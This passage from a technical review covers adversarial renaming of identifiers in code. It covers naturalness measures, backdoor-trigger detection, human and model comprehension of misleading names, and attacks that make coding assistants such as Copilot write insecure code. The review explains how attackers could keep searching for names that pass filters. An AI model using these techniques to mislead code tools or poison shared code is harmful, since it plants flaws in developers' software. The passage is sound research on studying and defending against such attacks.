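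The researchers compared rankings because a cosine of 0.3 can be high in one embedding and low in another. For the same reason, a fixed limit such as the 0.85 in RNNS means little outside the model its designers chose it for.

An embedding can also raise its correlation over all pairs by scoring clearly unrelated names, such as "events" and "rchecked", as dissimilar, which is easy. An attack uses only the names closest to the old one, where errors are more serious. FastText's nearest neighbor to "minText" was "maxText", and its five nearest to "setInterval", which starts a repeating timer in JavaScript, included "clearInterval", which stops one. Another embedding, which learns from the structure of code, correctly put "total" closest to "count" but also put "cols" closest to "rows". Abbreviations were hard for every method, and more than half of the correlations for them were negative, although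 this test used only a small subset of the pairs.

*IdBench* did not test contextual embeddings like those in ALERT, which may do better.

### Surprisal and what people prefer

Casalnuovo and colleagues found that people tend to prefer code with lower surprisal. Their experiment had 60 participants from Mechanical Turk who had passed a short test of reading Java. Each participant saw 80 pairs of equivalent lines, such as `new byte[10 + length]` and `new byte[length + 10]`, and chose the line they preferred in each pair. Their choices agreed with a simple language model 61.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The majority's choice for each pair agreed with the model 65.6% of the time.

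Agreement varied with the kind of change. The majority's choice matched the model's on 80% of the pairs that swapped the two sides of a comparison, 65% of those that swapped the terms of a sum or product, 67.5% of those that removed parentheses, and 50% of those that added them, which is no better than chance. The researchers had picked pairs with some of the largest differences in surprisal, so agreement on ordinary pairs would probably be lower.

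None of the pairs involved a renamed variable. Casalnuovo and colleagues also shuffled variable names within methods, but only language models scored the results. Surprisal typically rose by about 0.7 bits per token when variables of the same type exchanged names, and by about 1.7 bits when the types differed. So surprisal was higher, on average, when ordinary names were in the wrong places. The study did not test whether these scores match what a reader would find unnatural.

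The odds that a participant preferred the line with lower surprisal under the model were about 3.7 to 1 when that was the original line, but only 1.8 to 1 when it was the rewritten one. Casalnuovo and colleagues warn that this could be a risk for tools that use surprisal to guide rewriting. An attack that searched for new names with low surprisal would face the same risk, because it would rely on the model's scores where participants agreed with them less often.

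### Surprisal relative to the original code

Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, the revised version of their study of rewritten bugs, tested surprisal on code that developers had labeled natural or unnatural. More than three-quarters of the rewrites were renamings, so this test comes closer to the question of names. They started with cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the tokens t₁ to tₙ in a piece of code c:

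H(c) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Natural rewrites had higher cross-entropy than unnatural ones, the opposite of what a measure of naturalness should show. This happened because changing one name or expression leaves most of a method unchanged. Across the language models tested, the cross-entropy of the rewritten code had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with that of the original. The score was therefore measuring how unusual the original method was.

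Their remedy is Relative Naturalness Changes (RNC), which compares the cross-entropy of the rewritten bug b′ with that of the original b:

RNC = (H(b′) − H(b)) / H(b)

If a rewrite raises the average surprisal from 2.0 to 2.1 bits per token, its RNC is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05. A negative RNC means the rewrite made the code more predictable.

Le-Cong and colleagues measure how well RNC separates unnatural rewrites from natural ones using the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unnatural rewrite has a higher score than a randomly chosen natural one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. RNC reached 0.70 with Code Llama, a 7-billion-parameter code model from Meta, and 0.55 to 0.66 with three other models. Plain cross-entropy had AUCs of 0.40 to 0.49, slightly worse than chance.

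An AUC of 0.7 is too low for a dependable filter. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that rejected 80% of the unnatural rewrites would also reject about 54% of the natural ones. In this study, it would reject about 171 of the 214 unnatural rewrites and 346 of the 641 natural ones, so two-thirds of the rejected code would be natural. The AUC also leaves out the 243 rewrites on which the raters split three to two. Among these, RNC scores did not differ significantly between rewrites that leaned towards natural and those that leaned towards unnatural.

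Another weakness of RNC for judging names is that it averages over the whole method. Suppose a bad name adds 10 bits of surprisal without changing the number of tokens. In a 20-token method that averages 2 bits per token, the total rises from 40 to 50 bits and RNC is 0.25. In a 200-token method with the same average, the total rises from 400 to 410 bits and RNC is 0.025, although the name is just as bad.

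Le-Cong and colleagues also used RNC to select extra training data for RepairLLama, one of their repair tools. Adding the 20% of renamed examples with the best scores raised its share of exactly correct patches from 73.0% to 80.3%, while adding all of them lowered it to 61.0%. But the full set was five times as large, and the experiment did not include a random 20% for comparison, so it is unclear whether the names or the quantity caused the difference.

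Surprisal works better when a defender can add it up over many programs. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this to find the hidden triggers of backdoor attacks in training data. Its tool, KillBadCode, deletes each token in turn, records how much more predictable the rest of the code becomes, and adds up the gains for each token over the whole dataset. It then removes every program that contains any of the ten tokens with the highest totals. It found all the poisoned programs in 20 tests, and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the clean ones on average according to the paper's summary, or about 7% according to its results table. The false alarm rate was highest, up to 23.4%, for the attack that renames variables. A simple model that looks at only four tokens at a time did much better than CodeBERT or Code Llama, perhaps because the larger models use distant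 context to make sense of an odd token. The method relies on the attacker repeating a trigger in many programs, whereas an ordinary renaming attack can use different names each time. A trigger as common as "get" keeps the code predictable, but it makes a weak backdoor because most clean programs contain it too.

### GPT-4's scores for successful attacks

Mu and colleagues scored naturalness with a judge model instead of a formula. They collected more than 50,000 successful adversarial examples from four renaming attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, and had a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 rate each one from 1 to 5. The prompt contained the original program and the changed one, which was labelled as adversarial. They asked GPT-4 how relevant each new name was to its role in the program and whether the name looked reasonable to an experienced programmer. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis and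 gave a single score covering both criteria.

The table shows the average for each attack, and the lowest and highest averages over the nine combinations of model and task:

| Attack | Average score | Range of averages |
|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack | 2.33 | 1.80 to 2.62 |
| ALERT | 1.94 | 1.40 to 2.17 |
| WIR-Random | 1.18 | 1.07 to 1.29 |
| MHM | 1.16 | 1.03 to 1.28 |

The two attacks that use a language model to choose replacement names did better than the two that choose them at random, as they did with human raters and on most of Du and colleagues' measures. But all the scores are low. Mu and colleagues write that no attack scored above 2, although their own figure for BeamAttack is slightly higher than that.

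The overall averages also make ALERT and BeamAttack look somewhat better, because every successful example counts equally and both attacks scored best on summarization, where attacks succeed most often. On clone detection and vulnerability detection, ALERT averaged between 1.40 and 1.79.

### Why ALERT scored near 4 with people

In Yang and colleagues' user study, ALERT's names scored close to 4 on average, about twice the score GPT-4 gave them. Mu and colleagues' check against human raters suggests that GPT-4 is not simply a harsher judge than people are.

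Mu and colleagues had six computing professionals, each with at least three years' programming experience, score examples from the same collection. For ALERT, the human score and GPT-4's were identical on 49% of examples and within one point on 90%. If GPT-4's average on these examples was close to its overall figure of 1.94, the human average could be at most about 1.94 + 0.41 + 0.40 = 2.75. This upper limit assumes that people scored ALERT one point higher than GPT-4 did on 41% of examples and four points higher, the largest difference possible, on the remaining 10%. So people also gave ALERT low scores under these conditions.

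One difference between the studies is in the programs. Yang and colleagues' raters saw only short C functions on which three attacks had all succeeded against a weak vulnerability detector. Mu and colleagues used Java programs and much more accurate models, and they kept successful examples whether or not the other attacks had also succeeded. Misleading an accurate model may take more new names, or odder ones. ALERT's lowest average, 1.40, fits this explanation. It came from the vulnerability detector built on CodeBERT, which was 98.9% accurate and which ALERT misled on only 1.67% of programs.

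The questions also differed. Yang and colleagues' raters judged whether a name looked natural and kept the old meaning, while GPT-4 scored how well it fitted its role in the program, by the standard of an experienced programmer. Calling the changed code adversarial may also have lowered the scores. GPT-4 was shown only one changed version at a time, so ALERT's names could not benefit from comparison with MHM's. No study has varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

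### How far the judge model agrees with people

The agreement rates show that people and GPT-4 used similar parts of the scale, but we can learn little from them about whether both objected to the same examples. GPT-4 gave ALERT a 2 on roughly 45% of examples and a score between 1 and 3 on more than 90%. A rater who gave every ALERT example a 2 would therefore have matched GPT-4 almost as often as the six professionals did. For MHM, the professionals matched GPT-4 exactly on 86% of examples, but GPT-4 gave about 85% of the examples a 1.

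Mu and colleagues also cite Mann-Whitney p-values below 0.05 as evidence of consistency. A low p-value on that test indicates a difference between two sets of scores, so it would normally count against consistency.

Correlations with the human scores are more informative. The table gives the average of three correlation coefficients for each measure. The measures include the scores of EP-Shield, a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that Mu and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-4's scoring. If the change rates, edit distance and perplexity are useful measures, their correlations should be negative, because lower values should mean more natural code.

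| Measure | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Perplexity (derived from average surprisal) | −0.03 |
| CodeBLEU (shared words, syntax and data flow) | 0.04 |
| Identifier change rate | −0.21 |
| Token change rate | −0.30 |
| Average edit distance | −0.44 |
| Average code similarity | 0.44 |
| CodeBERTScore (similarity token by token) | 0.44 |
| EP-Shield | 0.68 |

The perplexity result agrees with Le-Cong and colleagues' finding that the surprisal of changed code, taken alone, mostly reflects the surprisal of the original code. The two change rates that Du and colleagues used to measure quality also did poorly, presumably because they depend on how many names changed and not on what the new names are.

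EP-Shield is clearly the best of these measures, but the 0.68 figure may overstate how well it judges individual names. The comparison appears to pool all four attacks, two of which choose names at random. A score that only separated random names from plausible ones would therefore correlate with human opinion, even if it couldn't help choose between two plausible names.

### False alarms and repaired names

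Ratings of adversarial names by people have generally lacked unchanged code as a control. Mu and colleagues supply one for their judge model by having EP-Shield score 1,000 unchanged programs from each of their three datasets. The table shows the percentage that would count as attacked under three different rules:

| Task | Score of 2 or less | Score of 3 or less | Score of 4 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
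| Clone detection | 6.1 | 15.4 | 64.3 |
| Summarization | 9.5 | 16.8 | 60.5 |
| Vulnerability detection | 3.9 | 7.3 | 62.3 |

These percentages imply that unchanged code averaged between 4.1 and 4.3, so original names score well below perfect but far above ALERT's 1.94. The comparison is not exact, because GPT-4 had the original program for reference when it scored ALERT, while a detector in real use would have only the code it was checking.

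Mu and colleagues suggest treating code with a score of 2 or less as attacked. With GPT-4's scores, this rule would catch 92% of ALERT's successful attacks on CodeBERT in clone detection. But where attacks are rare, most of the programs it flags would be clean. If ten of 10,000 programs had been attacked, the rule would flag about nine of them, along with about 600 clean ones.

EP-Shield can also replace suspicious names before the code reaches the victim model. In one example, a Java method called `float4` builds a floating-point number from four bytes. An attack renamed the method to `f256` and its parameter `d` to `j`, and the victim model summarized it as "Calculate the F256 value of two bits". EP-Shield then renamed the method to `calculateFloat` and its parameters to `byte1` through `byte4`, and the summary became "Calculate a float from four bytes". EP-Shield had no way of recovering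 the original names, but its replacements are clearer.

For attacks on CodeBERT, this repair restored the correct prediction in 98.8% of cases on clone detection and 95.9% on vulnerability detection, and it undid 91.1% of the attacks on summarization. The usual defense, training the victim model further on adversarial examples, achieved 89.3%, 92.2% and 74.7%. The gap was much larger for CodeGPT on clone detection, where the repair achieved 98.2% and further training achieved 20.8%.

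Repair also worked against RNNS, an attack EP-Shield was not trained on, in 87% to 99.5% of cases on vulnerability detection. It was less successful on authorship attribution, restoring 69% to 77% of the predictions. This is expected if a programmer's choice of names helps identify them, because a sensible replacement does not bring back the programmer's habits.

A successful repair does not show that the attack's names were unnatural. An attack picks names for their effect on one model, and almost any other reasonable name might remove that effect, even if the attack's name was a good one. Mu and colleagues do not compare repair with renaming everything to arbitrary plausible names. That comparison would show how much the repair's success depends on finding the bad names. They also do not report how often repair would turn a correct prediction on clean code into a wrong one, which matters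 because the defense has to process clean code too.

### How many attacks succeed with passable names

GPT-4's scores make it possible to estimate how often an attack both misleads its victim and produces names that a judge model would tolerate. The calculation multiplies the attack success rate by the share of successful examples that score 3 or more. For clone detection with CodeBERT, Du and colleagues give the success rates, and Mu and colleagues give the shares:

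- ALERT: 14.48% × 7.96% ≈ 1.2%
- MHM: 47.13% × 0.42% ≈ 0.2%

MHM succeeds more than three times as often as ALERT before the filter, but about a sixth as often after it. This estimate combines results from two papers that used the same dataset but trained their own victim models and ran the attacks separately.

Mu and colleagues also report their own success rates, so the same calculation can be done using their paper alone. For clone detection with CodeBERT, it gives about 0.9% for ALERT and 0.15% for MHM, almost the same ratio as before. MHM's figure is very uncertain because the published percentages are consistent with 1,425 successful examples, of which only six scored 3 or more.

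The next table extends the calculation to all four attacks and three tasks, using Mu and colleagues' figures for CodeBERT. Each cell shows the success rate in percent before and after the filter.

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.6 → 0.15 | 41.9 → almost 0 | 90.6 → 1.2 |
| WIR-Random | 28.7 → 0.26 | 15.0 → 0.18 | 70.5 → 1.2 |
| ALERT | 11.1 → 0.88 | 1.7 → 0.07 | 39.4 → 9.4 |
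| BeamAttack | 17.5 → 2.5 | 1.6 → 0.23 | 44.7 → 19.1 |

Hardly any successful attacks remain on the two classification tasks. On summarization, BeamAttack would still succeed on nearly a fifth of programs, but success there means the summary became much worse, and a summary can reasonably change when names change.

A cut-off stricter than 3 would lower the figures further. If ALERT's examples had to score at least 4, its rate on clone detection would fall from 0.88% to about 0.3%. However, a reviewer applying that cut-off would also reject about 15% of unchanged programs.

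All these figures understate what a determined attacker could do, because the attacks were not designed to pass the filter. ALERT stops at the first set of names that misleads the model. An attacker who knew about the filter would discard a set with a low score and keep searching. Suppose a vulnerable program had five sets of names that worked, each with an independent 8% chance of scoring 3 or more. At least one set would pass in 34% of such programs (1 − 0.92⁵), and ALERT's filtered rate on clone detection would be nearly 5% instead of 1.2%. The number five is invented, and sets of names for the same program would hardly be independent, but the filtered rates are clearly too low for an attacker who keeps searching.

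Mu and colleagues propose using the score as a constraint on attacks. They estimate that calling GPT-4 for each of about 2,000 queries would cost around $18 per adversarial example at the prices they paid, and they offer their smaller model as a cheaper substitute. An attacker could also avoid most of that cost by scoring only the sets of names that had already misled the victim model.

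## What meaningless and misleading names do to human readers and language models

Ratings and automatic scores mostly measure whether a name looks right in context, rather than whether it is accurate. A meaningless name such as `IXSfZ` is easy to notice but gives the reader no false information, while a reviewer could easily miss a misleading one, such as `min` for a maximum. A naturalness constraint excludes names like `IXSfZ` but may allow `min`, so it could leave an attack with the names that harm readers more. Comprehension experiments test this by changing the names and measuring how well people or models perform tasks that require understanding the code.

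### Developers reading real names and single letters

Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), asked nine professional developers to explain what six Java methods from popular libraries did. They hid the method names. Some developers saw the original variable names, while others started with the letters a, b, c and so on. After each answer, or after ten minutes, the researchers showed the second group more of the real names. The times below run until a developer gave the right answer, so the second group's times reflect some help from real names.

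| Method | Minutes, original names | Minutes, letters first |
|---|---|---|
| reverse | 2.5 to 8 | 7 to 19 |
| indexOfAny | 2 to 7 | 12.5 to 22 |
| substringsBetween | 6 to 15 | 15 to 18 |
| repeat | 3.5 to 6.5 | 5 to 11 |
| replaceChars | 4.5 to 10, but two of four wrong | 8 to 12, all right |
| abbreviateMiddle | One wrong, one gave up after 21 | About the same time, all right |

People who started with letters in place of names were significantly slower on `reverse`, `indexOfAny` and `substringsBetween`. Names also helped people notice details. Everyone who began `reverse` with letters missed the significance of a "-1" in the code until they saw the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`.

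On the last two methods in the table, only developers who had the original names from the start made mistakes. `replaceChars` swaps individual characters for others, and its parameters are called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. These names misled three of the four developers who saw them from the start into thinking the method was an ordinary search-and-replace of whole strings, and only one of the three changed his mind. The developers who began with letters in place of names had already studied the code when the original names appeared, and they understood the method as soon as they saw some of them.

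With groups this small, two wrong answers could be chance. But misleading names evidently get into well-known software without any attacker. Avidan and Feitelson realized only during the experiment that half of their six methods had bad names. In `abbreviateMiddle`, an integer is called `targetSting`, a misspelling of `targetString`, which suggests text.

Meaningless or short names do not hurt every task. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (2018), 88 Java developers found an error in what the code did about 14% faster with descriptive names than with shorter, less descriptive ones. The advantage disappeared when they looked for a syntax error, which a person can find without understanding the program. In *How Developers Choose Names* (2021), Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hofmeister and colleagues that people understand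 code faster with full, descriptive names. However, the experiments in *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017) found no significant difference in people's ability to modify functions when the variable names varied. A survey in the same work found that people strongly associate certain letters with certain types and meanings, so even a single letter can be informative.

### Students predicting a program's output

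Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, compared meaningless and misleading names directly. Fifty computer science undergraduates each had 75 minutes to predict the output of 12 short functions with only pencil and paper. The researchers prepared several versions of ten JavaScript and ten Python functions. One version kept the original variable names, another used meaningless labels such as `var_bc5a`, and a third used misleading names from unrelated real code. Other versions scrambled the order of execution. The function itself had the neutral name `myFunct` in every version except the misleading one, which gave it a misleading name too.

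The students were right 40.5% of the time with the original names, 38.7% with meaningless names and 38.0% with misleading ones. Each figure is based on 106 to 131 answers, so gaps of about two points could easily be due to chance.

The averages also combine opposite results for JavaScript and Python. In JavaScript, accuracy fell from 43% with the original names to 21% with meaningless names and 26% with misleading ones. In Python, it rose from 38% with the original names to 53% with meaningless names and 50% with misleading ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged hasty guesses, but they did not test this. Each figure is based on only about 60 answers, so the rise could be partly due to chance.

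Students took about 140 seconds on average to answer with the original code and roughly a minute longer with the altered versions. In most versions, correct answers tended to come faster than wrong ones, but with misleading names they were slower in both languages. This fits the `replaceChars` result. People who answer quickly may be relying on the names, while those who trace the values step by step can find out that the names are wrong.

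### How seldom two developers choose the same name

A test of naturalness might compare an attack's name with the one the original programmer chose. Feitelson and colleagues show why this would be a poor test. They described programming situations to 234 students and professional developers, in either Hebrew or English, and asked them to name the variables, constants and functions. They then estimated the probability that two developers would choose the same name:

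P = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose name i. If half chose `size`, 30% `fileSize` and 20% `length`, P would be 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, or 38%. In the actual answers, the median P over 47 versions of the questions was 6.9%, and values ranged from 2.5% to 64.6%.

Even 6.9% is a little high, because the formula counts each answer as matching itself. For one question, 41 people gave 40 different names. Only one of the 820 pairs of people agreed (0.1%), but the formula gives 2.6%. With the 35 to 55 answers that most questions received, a reported 6.9% corresponds to a true rate of about 4% to 5%.

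Later experiments had similar results. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) gave people actual code with letters as variable names and asked for better names. The median probability of a match was 6.0%, compared with 4.9% in *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021).

People disagree largely about what to include in a name. In one of Alpern and colleagues' programs, a constant held the points for each correct quiz answer. A word for "score" appeared in 95% of the suggested names, but people differed on whether the points belonged to the question or the answer, and on whether to mention that the answer had to be correct. Both `points_per_question` and `correct_answer_score` are sensible names.

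A test that accepted only the original name would therefore reject well over 90% of the names other developers would have chosen. Accepting only a language model's top prediction would cause a similar problem, because even the most popular name usually accounts for a small share of people's choices.

People agree much more about what a given name means. Of 100 people asked about `arrangeFilesByName(files)`, 98 said that it sorts files. They agreed less on details, with 49 people thinking `pay(hours, rate)` calculates a sum and 36 thinking it transfers the money. It would be better to ask readers what they think a name means and check their answers against the code than to test whether names match. This would catch the name `min` being used for a maximum, however common `min` is as a name.

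### Small models on the students' programs

In June 2026, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the students' 20 programs to seven small language models. Four were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers varied the prompt, for example by asking for line-by-line simulation or by limiting the length of the answer, and ran each model 500 times on each version of the code. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs for the students and for the five models that scored above 6% on the original code:

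| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B (reasoning) | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

The two strongest models' scores barely fell when names became meaningless, but fell 11 to 12 points when names became misleading. The code still contained everything needed to work out the answer, so the false names must have interfered. The DeepSeek reasoning model lost about 20 points in JavaScript and 5 in Python. These percentages come from many runs on only 20 programs, so a few programs could strongly affect them.

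Le and colleagues also report that the most experienced students did better with misleading names (55.6% correct) than with the original ones (40.5%), and that no model showed this pattern. But these "experts" were undergraduates, and the difference could easily be chance, since the 55.6% appears to come from 15 correct answers out of 27.

To measure how far a new name strays from the old one in meaning, Le and colleagues compute an embedding for each name on its own. Their semantic distance combines the cosine distance between the two embeddings with a term that rises if the new name is more suggestive than the old. They average this over all the renamed identifiers in a program. Since any renaming creates some distance, they then subtract the distance D that meaningless names produce:

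misframing = D(original → misleading) − D(original → meaningless)

If the two distances were 0.7 and 0.4 (invented figures), the misframing would be 0.3. As with other embedding scores, swapping `min` and `max` may count as only a small change.

The researchers used a larger set of 50 problems and nine models to look for confident errors. They measured a model's confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in its response, and counted a wrong answer as confident if its score was at least one standard deviation above the model's average for the same type of prompt. They also measured how much of the model's uncertainty occurred at identifiers as it generated the response.

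| Responses to code with misleading names | Number | Correct | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low distance and low uncertainty on identifiers | 202 | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| Top fifth for distance | 450 | 33.1% | 6.9% |
| Top fifth for uncertainty on identifiers | 450 | 36.0% | 8.4% |
| Top fifth for both | 80 | 21.3% | 10.0% |

Le and colleagues go too far in concluding that misleading names cause confident errors only when both conditions hold. The 10.0% rate represents eight responses, and the rate was nearly as high for uncertainty on identifiers alone. The drop in accuracy to 21.3% is somewhat better evidence that the combination matters. Misleading names also did not generally make models more confident when wrong. Compared with meaningless names, confidence in wrong answers rose on 24 problems and fell on 26.

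### Larger models in the Face/Off study

Shen and colleagues used Face/Off, a September 2026 framework, to compare placeholders such as `var0` with names borrowed from unrelated programs. Face/Off covers larger models and more tasks, and also tests similar names chosen with CodeBERT. The main tasks are deciding whether a description matches a piece of code, finding code from a description, summarizing code, and completing a partly written function. The table gives percentage scores for three of the general-purpose models on two of these tasks. For completion, the score is the share of functions that passed their tests.

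| Task and model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Matching, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Matching, Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Completion, GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| Completion, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| Completion, Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |

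Borrowed names hurt performance most on every task. In matching, the models mostly erred by rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of these with the original names but 39% with borrowed ones. The drop was even steeper in code search, where CodeBERT's score fell from 93 with the original names to 73 with placeholders and 37 with borrowed names. This score is 100 if the right program always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

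Natural-looking names can still harm a model's performance, most clearly in code completion. All three models did worse with similar names than with placeholders such as `var0`, although a programmer would be more likely to choose a similar name. Shen and colleagues suggest that similar names introduce associations that placeholders do not, but they did not test this.

The errors also tended to match the borrowed names. One function computed the mean absolute deviation of a list, the average distance of its numbers from their mean. After Shen and colleagues renamed it `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo completed it with code that counted even and odd numbers. On average, summaries of renamed programs were closer to the description of the program that supplied the names than to a random description, but closest to the correct one.

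When the researchers changed one name at a time, changing the function name harmed summaries most, followed by changing a parameter name and then a local variable name. Developers in Avidan and Feitelson's study likewise found parameter names more helpful than local variable names in 79% of cases.

Shen and colleagues warned the models that names might have changed and asked them to replace all names with placeholders before summarizing the code. This raised several scores on code with borrowed names, but a gap remained. Further training on code with placeholders raised CodeT5's summary score on code with borrowed names from 11.7 to 15.0 but lowered its score on ordinary code from 22.6 to 20.9.

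### When nearby code gives the answer

Names mattered much less when the models had to state a variable's type and a nearby line made it clear. For instance, a variable that starts as `[]` is a list whatever its name. On 317 such variables, GPT-4o-mini was right 82.6% of the time with the original name, 79.5% with a placeholder and 84.9% with a name that suggested the wrong type. The other two models' accuracy changed by less than three points.

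In this task, the answer was close at hand, and Shen and colleagues renamed only the variable in question. In the main tasks they renamed everything eligible, so part of the contrast may come from the number of names changed.

The evidence probably also has to be easy to use. A program's output can be worked out entirely from its code, yet in the June study misleading names lowered the two strongest models' scores on predicting output by more than ten points. Reading a type off one line takes a single step, but predicting an output can take dozens, and a false name can cause a mistake at any of them.

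### Wrong names that survived reconstruction

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested whether a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, would correct false names while turning scrambled JavaScript back into readable code. One program simulated a network of points that push one another apart. Before scrambling it, he renamed the repulsive force `attraction` and the damping `amplification`. The scrambled file still contained these names in encoded form.

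Claude kept wrong names in all eight ordinary runs on this program and in all five on a second program, which finds routes on a map. In 15 of 17 runs checked by hand, the comments described the operation correctly beside a variable with the wrong name. Claude therefore seems to have understood the operation, but a developer who copied the code without its comments would still get the wrong name.

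Telling Claude to check each name against the mathematics, or warning it that the names might be adversarial, made no difference in any run. But when asked to write a fresh implementation, Claude used `attraction` in one run of five instead of all five, and never used `amplification`. One explanation is that Claude treated the first task as translation, where keeping the source's names is arguably correct.

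Even implausible names such as `combustion` for repulsion and `invoice` for an estimate of distance survived in all five runs. But when every name came from engineering vocabulary, Claude restored the proper physics terms each time. It also corrected wrong names in code that had never been scrambled, though these were single exploratory runs. The study covers only two programs, and its sole author designed the tests and scored the comments knowing which names were false. It therefore shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is.

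### Which names harm which readers

Meaningless names mainly slow people down. Misleading names are more likely to lead them to a quick wrong answer, and the readers who avoid that mistake are often those who take longer. The evidence that misleading names do more harm than meaningless ones is stronger for models, whose performance dropped more with misleading names than with placeholders on nearly every task where names mattered. An attack that replaces random strings with natural-looking but false names may therefore become both harder to notice and more harmful.

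Reasoning seems to protect a model better against missing names than against false ones. The two strong reasoning models in the June study could work without informative names, but they did not reason significantly longer when names were misleading than when they were meaningless. Correct answers took about 962 tokens of reasoning with misleading names and 925 with meaningless ones. Programs that were harder for the students also tended to be harder for the reasoning models, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, compared with 0.10 or less for the other models.

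None of them had more than 7 billion parameters, and far stronger reasoning models now exist. Face/Off included no reasoning models, and Guzmán Lorenzo's published settings for Claude list no reasoning mode. These experiments did not test whether today's strongest models would detect a false name when reasoning at length.

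## Renamed code read by AI coding assistants

A vulnerability detector only analyzes existing code, but an AI coding assistant also reads it as context for writing new code. An attacker who renames identifiers in one file may be able to make the victim's assistant write a flaw into another, so that the flaw appears only in the new code.

The victim may never open the renamed file, because assistants add existing code to their requests automatically. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Cursor. All seven took code from the file the developer was editing, six also took it from other files in the project, and two from other projects. None gave the developer a way to view, limit or log what it had collected.

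The names in such an attack must influence a model, but they may only need to escape casual notice from people. How much scrutiny they get depends on how the file reaches the victim. Štorek and colleagues assume a malicious contributor who can commit changes to a shared project, where other contributors may still review the renaming. In *NameTrap* (October 2026), Chang, Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes a file on a public site and a developer later brings it into a project. In that case, perhaps nobody on the victim's side reads the names.

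The developer's request also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Beyond the Payload*, a benchmark from August 2026, tested coding agents (assistants that can explore a project, edit files and run commands by themselves) in 20 real repositories that the researchers had poisoned. In the benchmark, attack success differed by up to 4.5 times between types of task. When the task was to run a project's tests, attacks often succeeded and the agents seldom raised an alert. The benchmark does not concern renaming, but a renaming attack would exploit the same habit of bringing in unfamiliar repositories.

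### Bugs and security flaws caused by renamed context

Štorek and colleagues attacked one real product, GitHub Copilot, by dropping one word from a variable name in a small web application. Copilot had written a safe database search for the application before the change, but afterward it wrote one open to SQL injection, in which a visitor enters database commands in a search box. The result was consistent over several sessions. GitHub fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

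Their main experiments simulated an assistant instead. They gave eight language models a programming problem and three solved problems from the same dataset, and asked them to follow the style of the solved ones and reuse their functions where possible. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long superseded. The researchers replaced names in the context with names from real Python code, searching for a replacement that turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

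The experiments on ordinary bugs used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of the HumanEval and MBPP problem sets with more thorough tests. The average attack success rate was 83.67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 92% of the HumanEval+ problems it had originally solved, and GPT-4.1 failed on 82%. Some bugs were easy to miss. For nearly half of the HumanEval+ problems, at least one model wrote faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests.

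The second experiment used CWEval, a set of tasks with separate tests for function and security. An attack counted as successful only if the new code worked but was insecure, which happened in 52.26% of cases on average. In the examples Štorek and colleagues analyze, the models left out a safety check they had included before. Such code looks normal, so a reviewer has to notice that the check is missing.

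These security results come from very few tasks. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 25 tasks, of which each model solved 9 to 13 correctly before the attack. The highest attack success rate, 66.67%, therefore corresponds to about six of nine tasks for one model, and GPT-4.1's 50% to six of twelve.

A problem also counts as broken in these success rates if any one of many attempts worked. The attacks on ordinary bugs needed 20 to 501 queries on average, and those on security needed about 2,900 to 5,900. If each renaming had an independent 1% chance of producing a wrong answer, 200 attempts would produce at least one wrong answer in 87% of cases (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A high success rate therefore shows that an attacker who can reproduce the victim's setup and try many names will often find one that works, but the risk from any single name could still be low.

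In the main experiments, the models chose the most likely token at every step, which is close to what assistants do in practice. When the researchers allowed more randomness, the attack's success rate against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+ rose from 50.6% to 99.6%. They interpret this as greater vulnerability, but with that much randomness a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the errors would probably have occurred without renaming.

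### What the measures of naturalness leave out

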